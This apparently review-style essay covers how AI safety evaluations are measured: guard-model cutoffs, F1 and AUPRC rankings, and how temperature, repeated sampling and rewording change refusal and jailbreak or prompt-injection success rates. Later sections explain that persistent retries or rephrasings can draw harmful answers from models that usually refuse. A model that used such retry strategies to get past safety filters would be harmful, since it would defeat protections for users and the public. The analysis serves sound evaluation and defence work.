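Most guard models, the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, are themselves language models, trained to read a message and reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes anything, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a numerical score, and these scores hold more information than the one-word verdict. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, convert the scores of the two words, z_safe and z_unsafe, into a probability:

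p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The guard flags a message if p, the probability it gives to "unsafe", is at or above a cutoff, which the customer can change. A developer who ignores the probabilities and takes the likelier of the two words, "safe" or "unsafe", is in effect using a cutoff of 0.5. If the score of "unsafe" is 2 lower than the score of "safe", p is about 0.12. That developer would allow the message, but one using a cutoff of 0.1 would block it.

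Google's guard, ShieldGemma, works in much the same way. The guard is given a message and a rule and asked whether the message breaks the rule. The method then compares the guard's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" (*ShieldGemma*, 2024).

### Guards that return only a label

Wang and Li overstate the problem when they argue that a competing guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, can't be tuned like this. Their reason is that it writes its verdict as a line of text and offers only a strict mode, which treats "controversial" messages as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. But Qwen3Guard's weights are public, so anyone who runs it can read the probabilities behind its verdict, as Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) did in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. *TWGuard* (2026) likewise derives a probability from the first word that Meta's Llama Guard writes.

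Hosted services that don't show the filter's probabilities do limit a customer's choice of cutoff. Google's Model Armor returns one of four levels, so a customer can choose among three useful cutoffs. If a service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the customer can't adjust the cutoff at all.

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning can make a safety detector more accurate overall but cause it to miss more harmful content at strict settings. The reasoning may also add little. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had one such guard redo its reasoning, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, was slightly better at detecting harmful answers. It returns a single probability that a customer can compare with any cutoff.

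### The best cutoff was near 0.1

SEA-SafeguardBench contains 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some are translated from existing English safety tests, native speakers wrote others about local topics, and the rest concern behaviour that people in the region may consider wrong.

Researchers usually summarise a guard's performance with F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate:

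F1 = 2 × harmful messages flagged / (all messages flagged + all harmful messages).

Tasawong and colleagues varied the cutoff for three safety filters. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a cutoff near 0.1 and fell as the cutoff rose, so testing them at 0.5 understated how well both could perform. For Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a filter, F1 hardly changed with the cutoff, and the model tended to flag too many harmless messages.

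An F1 peak at a cutoff near 0.1 also suggests that the two guards' scores were too low as estimates of the probability of harm. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the best cutoff would be half the best F1, or about 0.4 for a best F1 of about 0.8. This is because flagging one more message, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

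*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two other guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the strongest classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard made many mistakes with more than 90% confidence, and moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 would correct none of them. The cost rule would therefore give the wrong cutoff for such a guard.

### What happens to rankings

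Tasawong and colleagues also report each guard's F1 and false positive rate at a fixed cutoff, presumably the usual 0.5, and the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC averages precision over all the true positive rates a guard can reach as the cutoff moves. These are their results for five guards on the translated prompts, averaged over the eight languages:

| Guard | F1 | False positive rate | AUPRC |
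| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.9 | 55.1% | 87.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.6 | 12.2% | 90.8 |
| LionGuard-2 | 64.9 | 38.9% | 74.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.8 | 10.3% | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 31.6 | 3.8% | 80.3 |

LionGuard-2 has twice the F1 score of ShieldGemma 2B, but ShieldGemma 2B is better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2B's F1 is low because few of its scores reach the default cutoff. Llama Guard 3 8B has the highest AUPRC of the 22 systems in the full results but ranks ninth by F1. The eight systems with higher F1 scores each flagged at least 33% of harmless prompts.

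This raises F1 because 58% of the test prompts are harmful. A filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 73.6, higher than 12 of the 22 systems. On the English prompts, Gemma's F1 is 84.6 and Llama Guard's is 84.1. Together with their false positive rates, these scores imply that Gemma catches about 97% of harmful prompts and flags 44% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard catches about 79% and flags 12%. At the same rates, on the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, Gemma would raise about 4,400 false alarms and Llama Guard about 1,200. Their F1 scores would fall to about 4 and 12, putting Llama Guard ahead. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline messages than a safety benchmark, so both should raise fewer false alarms in practice.

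The same objection applies to the cutoff of 0.1. It gave the best F1 on a test with a great many harmful messages, and a chatbot whose users are nearly all harmless would probably need a higher cutoff. The experiment does establish that a ranking of guards at a cutoff of 0.5 depends heavily on where each guard's scores lie.

A low score at the default cutoff can therefore mean that the cutoff is too high or that the filter can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the results for Burmese include an example of each. ShieldGemma 2B flagged almost nothing and had an F1 of 8.2, but its AUPRC was 74.0, well above the 58 expected from random guessing, so a lower cutoff would help. OpenAI's Moderation service caught no harmful Burmese prompts, and its AUPRC of 58.3 was no better than guessing, so no cutoff would make it work well.

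### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

NIST compares face recognition products by setting them all to the same false positive rate, and the method works equally well for safety filters. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) used it in *BioFirewall* to compare chatbots with a classifier they had built for biosecurity screening. The test had 844 protein sequences, including 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless controls.

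The chatbots often declined to assess a sequence. Ali and colleagues analyzed the same answers twice, first excluding these refusals and then counting each one as a flag.

| Model | Refusals left out: true / false positive rate | Refusals counted as flags: true / false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4% / 0% | 83.2% / 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.1% / 1.5% | 83.0% / 8.0% |
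| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.3% |

Sonnet declined to assess 399 of the 482 toxin stand-ins and flagged two of the other 83. Its flag rate is 2.4% if refusals are excluded and 83.2% (401 of 482) if they count as flags. Haiku never declined, so its rate is the same either way.

The correct reading depends on what the surrounding software does when the chatbot refuses. If the software blocks the sequence, the second reading correctly describes the whole system, which also blocks more than a third of harmless sequences. If the software lets the sequence through, Sonnet's true positive rate is two in 482, or 0.4%. The first reading describes neither system, because it leaves out most of the toxin stand-ins. Ali and colleagues point out that a refusal reflects a policy and doesn't show that the model detected the hazard.

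If refusals count as flags, Opus catches 83% of toxins with a false positive rate of 8%, while the dedicated classifier, at its published cutoff, catches 72% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Because the false positive rates differ, these figures don't show which is better at telling toxins from harmless proteins. Ali and colleagues therefore loosened the classifier's cutoff until it also flagged 8% of the harmless sequences, about 29 of them. It then caught 98.8% of toxins, so the classifier is clearly better on this test.

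The match with Sonnet is less informative because any decent classifier will catch nearly all harmful sequences if it is allowed to flag 37.6% of harmless ones.

Classifiers are easier to tell apart at low false positive rates, but those rates are hard to measure. With 362 harmless sequences, the rate can only move in steps of 0.276 percentage points. Three false positives give 0.83% and four give 1.105%, so the classifier's "1%" result was measured at 1.105%. Ali and colleagues warn that this cutoff is unstable because only about four sequences determine it. Their 95% interval for the true positive rate of 72% runs from 43% to 89%. Four errors in 362 are also compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.3% to 2.8%.

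### Choosing the cutoff on the test data

A researcher who tries many cutoffs on a test set and reports the best result tends to overstate how well the filter will do on new messages, because the chosen cutoff partly fits chance features of that test set. Comparing this result with that of a competing filter tested at a fixed cutoff is also unfair to the competitor.

*ShieldGemma* reports that Google's 9B ShieldGemma model beat WildGuard by 4.3 F1 points, averaged over two external test sets. But the comparison uses ShieldGemma's "optimal F1", the score at its best cutoff, and WildGuard's score at its only setting, because WildGuard returned only a label. Wang and Li's comparison of guards lists the same optimal ShieldGemma scores for those two test sets beside fixed-setting scores for Qwen3Guard.

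Wang and Li's figures for Qwen3Guard 8B show how much choosing the mode separately for each test set can raise a filter's score. On ToxicChat, its F1 is 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, it is 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Over six sets of English prompts, both modes average about 84, below the 87.1 of Wang and Li's own guard. Picking the better mode for each set after seeing the results would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 88.3 and put it ahead.

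Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, checked whether choosing the cutoff on the test set had affected their results. Their guard reviews each action an AI agent proposes and lets it run, asks the user first or refuses it. The cutoff determines whether the guard lets the action run or asks. For their main results they used 0.68, which gave the lowest total of needless and missed questions on the test set. When they chose the cutoff on held-out training data instead, they got 0.65. Accuracy on the test set was 91.0% at 0.68 and 91.1% at 0.65. On an email service that the guard had not seen in training, moving from 0.68 to 0.65 lowered needless questions from 16.5% to 14.0% and raised missed questions from 7.7% to 9.7%.

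Choosing the cutoff on the test data did little harm here, as one would expect with a single adjustable number and 1,436 test cases. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the two results must come from differently trained versions of the guard. Chen and colleagues picked 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two error rates on the test set, yet that sum is 10.0 points at 0.68 and 9.8 at 0.65.

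Choosing a filter's cutoff on the same data used to test it can inflate its measured performance, especially when the test set is small. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that adjusting the cutoff raised its detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, and illustrates the gain on a benchmark of 50 items. An improvement that large is convincing only if the cutoff was chosen using separate data.

Choosing a cutoff on separate data is not enough if those data differ from the inputs the guard will receive in use. Among the services Chen and colleagues tested, the best cutoff was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, a far bigger difference than that between 0.68 and 0.65.

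In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public filter that flags an AI agent's reply when it repeats too much of the material the agent has read. For each of two language models, Xiao chose a cutoff meant to flag fewer than 2% of legitimate replies, and the filter flagged none of the 192 replies used to set it. When Xiao changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source material, the filter flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from the other, the latter an increase too large to be explained by chance.

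A cutoff can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers attached to a larger model. The paper keeps a probe's cutoff fixed while the larger model is updated, then divides the new false positive rate by the old one on the same harmless cases. A ratio of 1 means the update left the rate unchanged.

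### Reading error rates off an interpolated curve

Xiao also found a calculation error in DonkeyRail's published results. For one version of the filter, the reported false positive rate at a cutoff of 0.5 was 50%. Xiao counted the flagged messages directly and found that the filter had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless messages, or 1.5%.

The mistake came from how the software used the ROC curve. A program that draws such a curve typically stores error rates only at scores that occur in the data. This version of the filter makes a single yes-or-no split, so it gives every message one of two scores, one close to 0 and the other close to 1. At any cutoff between them, the filter flags the same 23 of the 1,500 harmless messages, or 1.5%. If the cutoff falls to the lower score, it flags all of them. The software had no stored entry for 0.5, so it drew a straight line between 1.5% and 100% and used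 a value near the middle, even though no cutoff would have made the filter flag half of the harmless messages.

DonkeyRail's developers had published results for 21 versions of the filter, all of which contained the error. Direct counting changed the false positive rate for 19 versions and at least one of the two error rates for all 21. Most filters give many different scores, so the straight line crosses smaller gaps and usually distorts the rates less. For the version that Xiao used in the other experiments, the false positive rate changed only from 2.16% to 1.93%. The error did not affect the areas under the curves.

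Readers can sometimes catch this error without the underlying data. A false positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless cases must give a whole number, apart from rounding. The reported rate of 2.158% on 1,500 messages would mean 32.37 false alarms.

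## How do temperature and repeated sampling change measured refusal and harm rates?

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it a minute later, whereas a safety filter usually gives the same message the same verdict every time. How much this randomness affects a safety test depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and on how many times the tester sends each request.

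### How temperature works

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). At each step the software converts the model's raw scores for the words in its vocabulary into probabilities and draws a word. If word i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the words. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request and only three words are possible. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" begin refusals, and "Sure" begins a harmful answer.

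| First word | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorry | 5 | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| Unfortunately | 3 | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Sure | 1 | 1.6% | 0.03% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the scores, which here makes the harmful opening about 48 times rarer. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the word with the highest score. Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software handles that setting by always picking the top word, which is called greedy decoding.

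Lowering the temperature makes a model do what it already tends to do with each request more consistently, so the average harm rate can rise or fall. If "Sure" had the score of 5 and "Sorry" the score of 1, halving the temperature would raise the chance of the harmful opening from 86.7% to 98.2%.

Testers can't always choose the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, ignore the setting and sample at an internal default, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

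### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, although in principle it gives the same one every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can change the order of its additions. If two words have almost the same score, rounding can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

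*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated greedy runs on a fixed set of prompts to measure how much the results varied. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical between runs. Most of the differences were inconsequential changes in wording, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and the paper's overall measure, the harm gap, moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. A difference of that size between two models could therefore be due to batching alone, even at temperature zero.

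### Larsen's test of stability

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds per temperature, giving 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict across the 20 settings. The next table shows the share of prompts whose verdict changed between the five seeds with the temperature held fixed.

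| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

For Llama, verdicts changed more than four times as often at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. For Qwen 3, most of the increase came between 0 and 0.3.

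These percentages depend on the number of seeds as well as on the model. If a prompt gets an unusual verdict 5% of the time, five answers have a 23% chance of including at least one, and 20 answers have a 64% chance. The same models will therefore look less stable in a study that uses more seeds.

The judge also caused some of the changes at temperature zero. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts for nine of those prompts.

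Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed verdict, but only 11.4% did if partial answers counted as refusals, so more than half of the prompts that changed only moved between refusals and partial answers. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable topic in Larsen's data. For 89% of these 112 requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Since they made up 13% of the prompts, they alone could produce an overall compliance rate of about 6%, which is what Larsen reports for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the measured harm may therefore have been copying text, which many people would consider less serious than helping with a weapon.

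### Stability and average harm are separate questions

The lowest average compliance rate in Larsen's study, 3.0%, came at temperature 1, where verdicts were generally least stable. Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to engage with the request. If so, the low rate reflects incoherent answers rather than better refusal.

Other studies found different patterns. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature. The failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 on 100 harmful prompts under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and the share of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. We should expect this variety from the formula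 for temperature, because the average rate depends on how many prompts a model leans towards answering and how many towards refusing.

A model that always complies with the same 3% of harmful prompts and refuses the rest is perfectly stable across repeated samples. A model that complies with every harmful prompt 3% of the time has the same average compliance rate, but it often switches between refusing and complying with the same prompt. The average alone doesn't distinguish these models, and an evaluator who reports only stability might prefer a model that reliably does harm.

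Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real problem for verdicts on individual prompts, but a smaller one for averages. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its 20 answers on 92.5% of the 876 prompts, so testing each prompt once would mislead on about 66 of them. With that many prompts and a compliance rate of 6%, however, randomness in the answers will rarely move the measured rate more than 1.6 percentage points from its average over many runs.

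*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) supports this distinction with a test of models on cancer drugs in cases where a mutation makes the tumour resistant. Each model answered every case three times at temperature 1. The share of resistant cases in which a model endorsed the drug varied by at most 4.8 points between repeats. Models more than ten points apart on the paper's main measure kept the same order in every repeat, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed places with GPT-4.1, 1.2 points away, and with GPT-4o, 6.3 points away.

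There is less evidence about the frontier models of 2026, and the best of it concerns gambles rather than refusals. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked four models to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing. They repeated each choice 50 times at temperature 1 and worked out the sure payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. That value had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5, but only 0.002 to 0.034 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but a larger standard deviation means it was the least stable.)

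In the same study, OpenAI's models mostly became steadier with each generation from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the greater stability of newer models to their calculating the expected payoff. A borderline harmful request has no such payoff to calculate, so newer models may not be as steady in what they refuse.

### The chance of at least one harmful answer

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k answers are harmless is (1 − p)^k. As with false matches in a large face database, the chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

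1 − (1 − p)^k.

When this formula enters a safety comparison, the number of tries can decide which model looks safer. Imagine that model A answers every harmful prompt harmfully 1% of the time. Model B always answers 2% of the prompts harmfully and never answers the others harmfully. The attack success rate, counted as the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, is then:

| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
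| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With one try, model B looks twice as dangerous as model A. By the third try the order has reversed, and with a hundred tries model A looks more than 30 times as dangerous as B. With a pass mark of 1.5% on one try, A would pass and B would fail, but a pass mark of 5% on a hundred tries would reverse those results.

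Real models fall between these extremes, with some prompts that often work and others that almost never do. The many-try rate for a whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts, each with its own p. For a given average one-try rate, the many-try rate is highest when every prompt has the same p, as in model A. When p varies, more of the extra tries go to prompts that have already succeeded or never will, and those tries don't raise the rate. Putting the average one-try rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the many-try rate.

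Published results on prompt injection for one frontier model are well below that limit. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every case had carried the same 4.7% risk, the later figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. Someone who saw only the 4.7% could greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do, or overestimate it by applying the formula to the average.

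Temperature also matters more when there are many tries. If sampling at temperature zero is perfectly repeatable, a hundred tries all give the same answer, so the many-try rate equals the one-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that as they raised the temperature, the share of harmful answers hardly changed, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries climbed. Many of the prompts that had often produced harmful answers became less likely to do so, while more of the prompts that had almost never produced them gained a small chance. These changes offset each other in the one-try average, but a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

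### Ten thousand tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used far more repeated samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent each of 313 harmful queries to five open models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, with no special wording to get around refusals. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or above counted as harmful.

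| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling found harmful answers to between 6 and 60 times as many queries. For Olmo, the number rose from one query (0.3%) to 56 (17.9%). The two columns also differ in temperature, but the rates kept rising as the researchers drew more answers at the same temperature, so repetition accounts for most of the difference.

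The results include a real example of the reversal described in the two-model example. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples, Llama answered fewer of the queries harmfully than Qwen did, but by 1,000 samples it answered more of them harmfully. A tester who draws 100 samples would therefore recommend a different model from one who draws 10,000.

The second column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of queries, not of answers. This figure is very sensitive to judge error. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries, even if every answer were harmless.

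Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. Sampling one wording thousands of times can therefore miss a risk that another wording would reveal in a few tries.

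### Which success rates can be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Accuracy depends on the prompts and the judge. The number of tries helps determine what a rate estimates, so even perfect measurement can't make rates based on different numbers of tries comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

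Researchers found that a well-known study of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, had compared two methods using different numbers of samples. The study reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for a rival. But its method sampled 392 answers per prompt and submitted the best one to the judge, while the rival got one answer. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The study's method may still be better, but comparing 89% with 31% doesn't establish that.

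Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study that used the same prompts and about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% against this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But anyone who tests a new jailbreak with 50 tries should at least show that it beats asking the plain question 50 times.

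*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests to an open model, Vicuna 7B. The methods' ranking reversed when both had the same limit on answers per request. Under the original rules, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting method could draw up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When each could draw at most five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%.

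The rewriting method also ran one search instead of its original five, so it had fewer starting points as well as fewer answers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, and they did not repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Their result shows that the ranking depended on the rules, but it doesn't show that the number of answers alone reversed it.

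In a second experiment, Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In the main test, with one answer per request, none of the 50 had produced a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, 50% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, according to a model acting as judge. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

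These results are consistent, because harmful answers to half of the requests could mean as few as 25 harmful answers among the 5,000, or 0.5%. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance of giving none when each of the 50 requests is tried once. A developer who tried each request once could therefore honestly report that the model refused everything, even if a critic who sampled repeatedly got harmful answers to half of the requests.

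Figures from the leading companies also count different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate per single attempt of 3.77% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of hidden instructions. A 15-attempt rate can't be lower than the one-attempt rate on the same test, so the mismatch can only make Opus 5 look worse. But the figures don't show that Opus 5 is safer, because the companies used different attacks.

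VentureBeat describes a more confusing pair of results. OpenAI reported a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which is the share of known attacks that fail, so higher is better. Anthropic reported a rate of 31.5% for one of its models working in a web browser, which is the share of attempts that succeed when the attacker adapts to the model's responses, so lower is better. Converting OpenAI's score to a 3.7% attack success rate would put both figures on the same scale, but they still wouldn't be comparable, because one measures known attacks and the other measures attacks that adapt.

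Asking the same question repeatedly also differs from holding a long conversation, in which each reply depends on what came before. The formula for k tries therefore doesn't apply to long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports single-request and multi-turn tests separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

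### How many tries does a test need?

The answer depends on what the tester wants to know. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer to a prompt, the tester needs

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small. A 1% risk takes 299 tries, and a risk of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Luo and Gowda (2026) recommend far fewer answers per prompt, concluding in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that about three reveal most of the observable harm. But they tested only small models, some weakly trained to refuse, and drew at most five answers per prompt. Although the measured harm levels off between three and five answers, it could still rise further at a thousand, as Angell and colleagues found in other models.

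Larsen also recommends at least three tries, but for a different purpose. When Larsen pooled all the temperatures, the majority verdict from three answers matched the verdict from all 20 on 95.1% of prompts, and using ten answers raised this to 97.8%. A few tries can show what a model usually does with a prompt, but they can't rule out rare answers, which a majority vote discards anyway.

To estimate the average one-try rate with a fixed number of tries, the tester should usually use them on new prompts rather than repeating old ones. Model B in the example has a 13% chance of giving no harmful answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts, even if each prompt is sent a million times. With 10,000 different prompts and one try each, it would give about 200 harmful answers.

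Angell and colleagues propose a cheaper way to measure rare harm, called importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification. Each harmful answer x counts for

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the modified model),

and the estimate is the total of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn. If the modified model is 100 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the inside of the model, so outside researchers can't apply it to a closed system without the developer's help.

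Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict many-try rates from a smaller number of ordinary tries. They assume that the success probabilities of different prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the researchers estimate them from the number of successes on each prompt. If S(n) is the share of prompts that succeed within n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is

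S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α.

A tenfold increase in tries therefore multiplies the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful response by 10^(−α). When α is small, many prompts have a success probability close to zero, so the harm rate rises more slowly than it does with a larger α.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of cases in which every attempt failed fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at a hundred, so α is about 0.25. If the pattern continued, the share would fall to about 21% at 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of about 79%. This is a rough extrapolation from two published points, and a proper estimate would use the results for each case.

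In their own tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found another reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where one jailbreak method had a lower success rate than a second method on the first try but a higher rate at 15 tries. A tester who fits the curve can predict such a reversal without running every try.

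The main risk is that the assumed shape may be wrong. For any fixed α above zero, the formula predicts that every prompt will eventually succeed, so it will exaggerate the danger if a model never answers some of them. A hundred tries can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a million. The experiments directly support the prediction for 1,000 tries, but a prediction for a million would depend mostly on the assumed shape.

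### Which rate matters?

The one-try rate is the natural measure for ordinary use, because most people who are refused will rephrase once or twice or give up. If a million people each send one harmful request to each model in the example, model A will give about 10,000 harmful answers and model B about 20,000. The total depends only on the average one-try rate, however the risk is spread over the prompts.

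Angell and colleagues support many-try tests by pointing out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will occur. They are right, and this is a good reason to measure small probabilities precisely. But to predict how many harmful answers a million people asking one question each will get, a developer needs a precise one-try average over realistic requests. The share of test prompts that fail at least once in 10,000 tries doesn't provide that average, because it describes what happens when one person keeps asking.

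The many-try rate better measures the risk from someone determined to misuse the model, because that person can ignore 99 refusals and use the hundredth answer. Automating the extra tries takes little effort. When one useful answer could do great damage, a model that usually refuses still offers little protection.

The number of tries to allow depends on the attacker's situation. A person who runs an open model at home can try as often as their computer allows. On a hosted service, the company may notice repeated harmful requests and suspend the account. If it always suspended the account by the tenth request, the relevant figure for model A would be at most 9.6% rather than 63%. The attacker must also recognise a useful answer, whereas in a test the judge picks out the harmful ones. The formula therefore overstates how much a hundred answers would help someone who can't tell a working recipe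 from a plausible mistake.

Model B's steady 2% would be less reassuring than it looks in the table, because people can reword their requests. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of being one that model B always answers, at least one of 100 wordings would succeed 87% of the time, more often than 100 tries at model A. Versions of the same request are probably not that independent, but the large effects of rewording on Phi-4 and the other models suggest that the success rate over many tries of one fixed wording can badly understate how often a persistent person could succeed.

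## Does a test of the bare model say how the product behaves?

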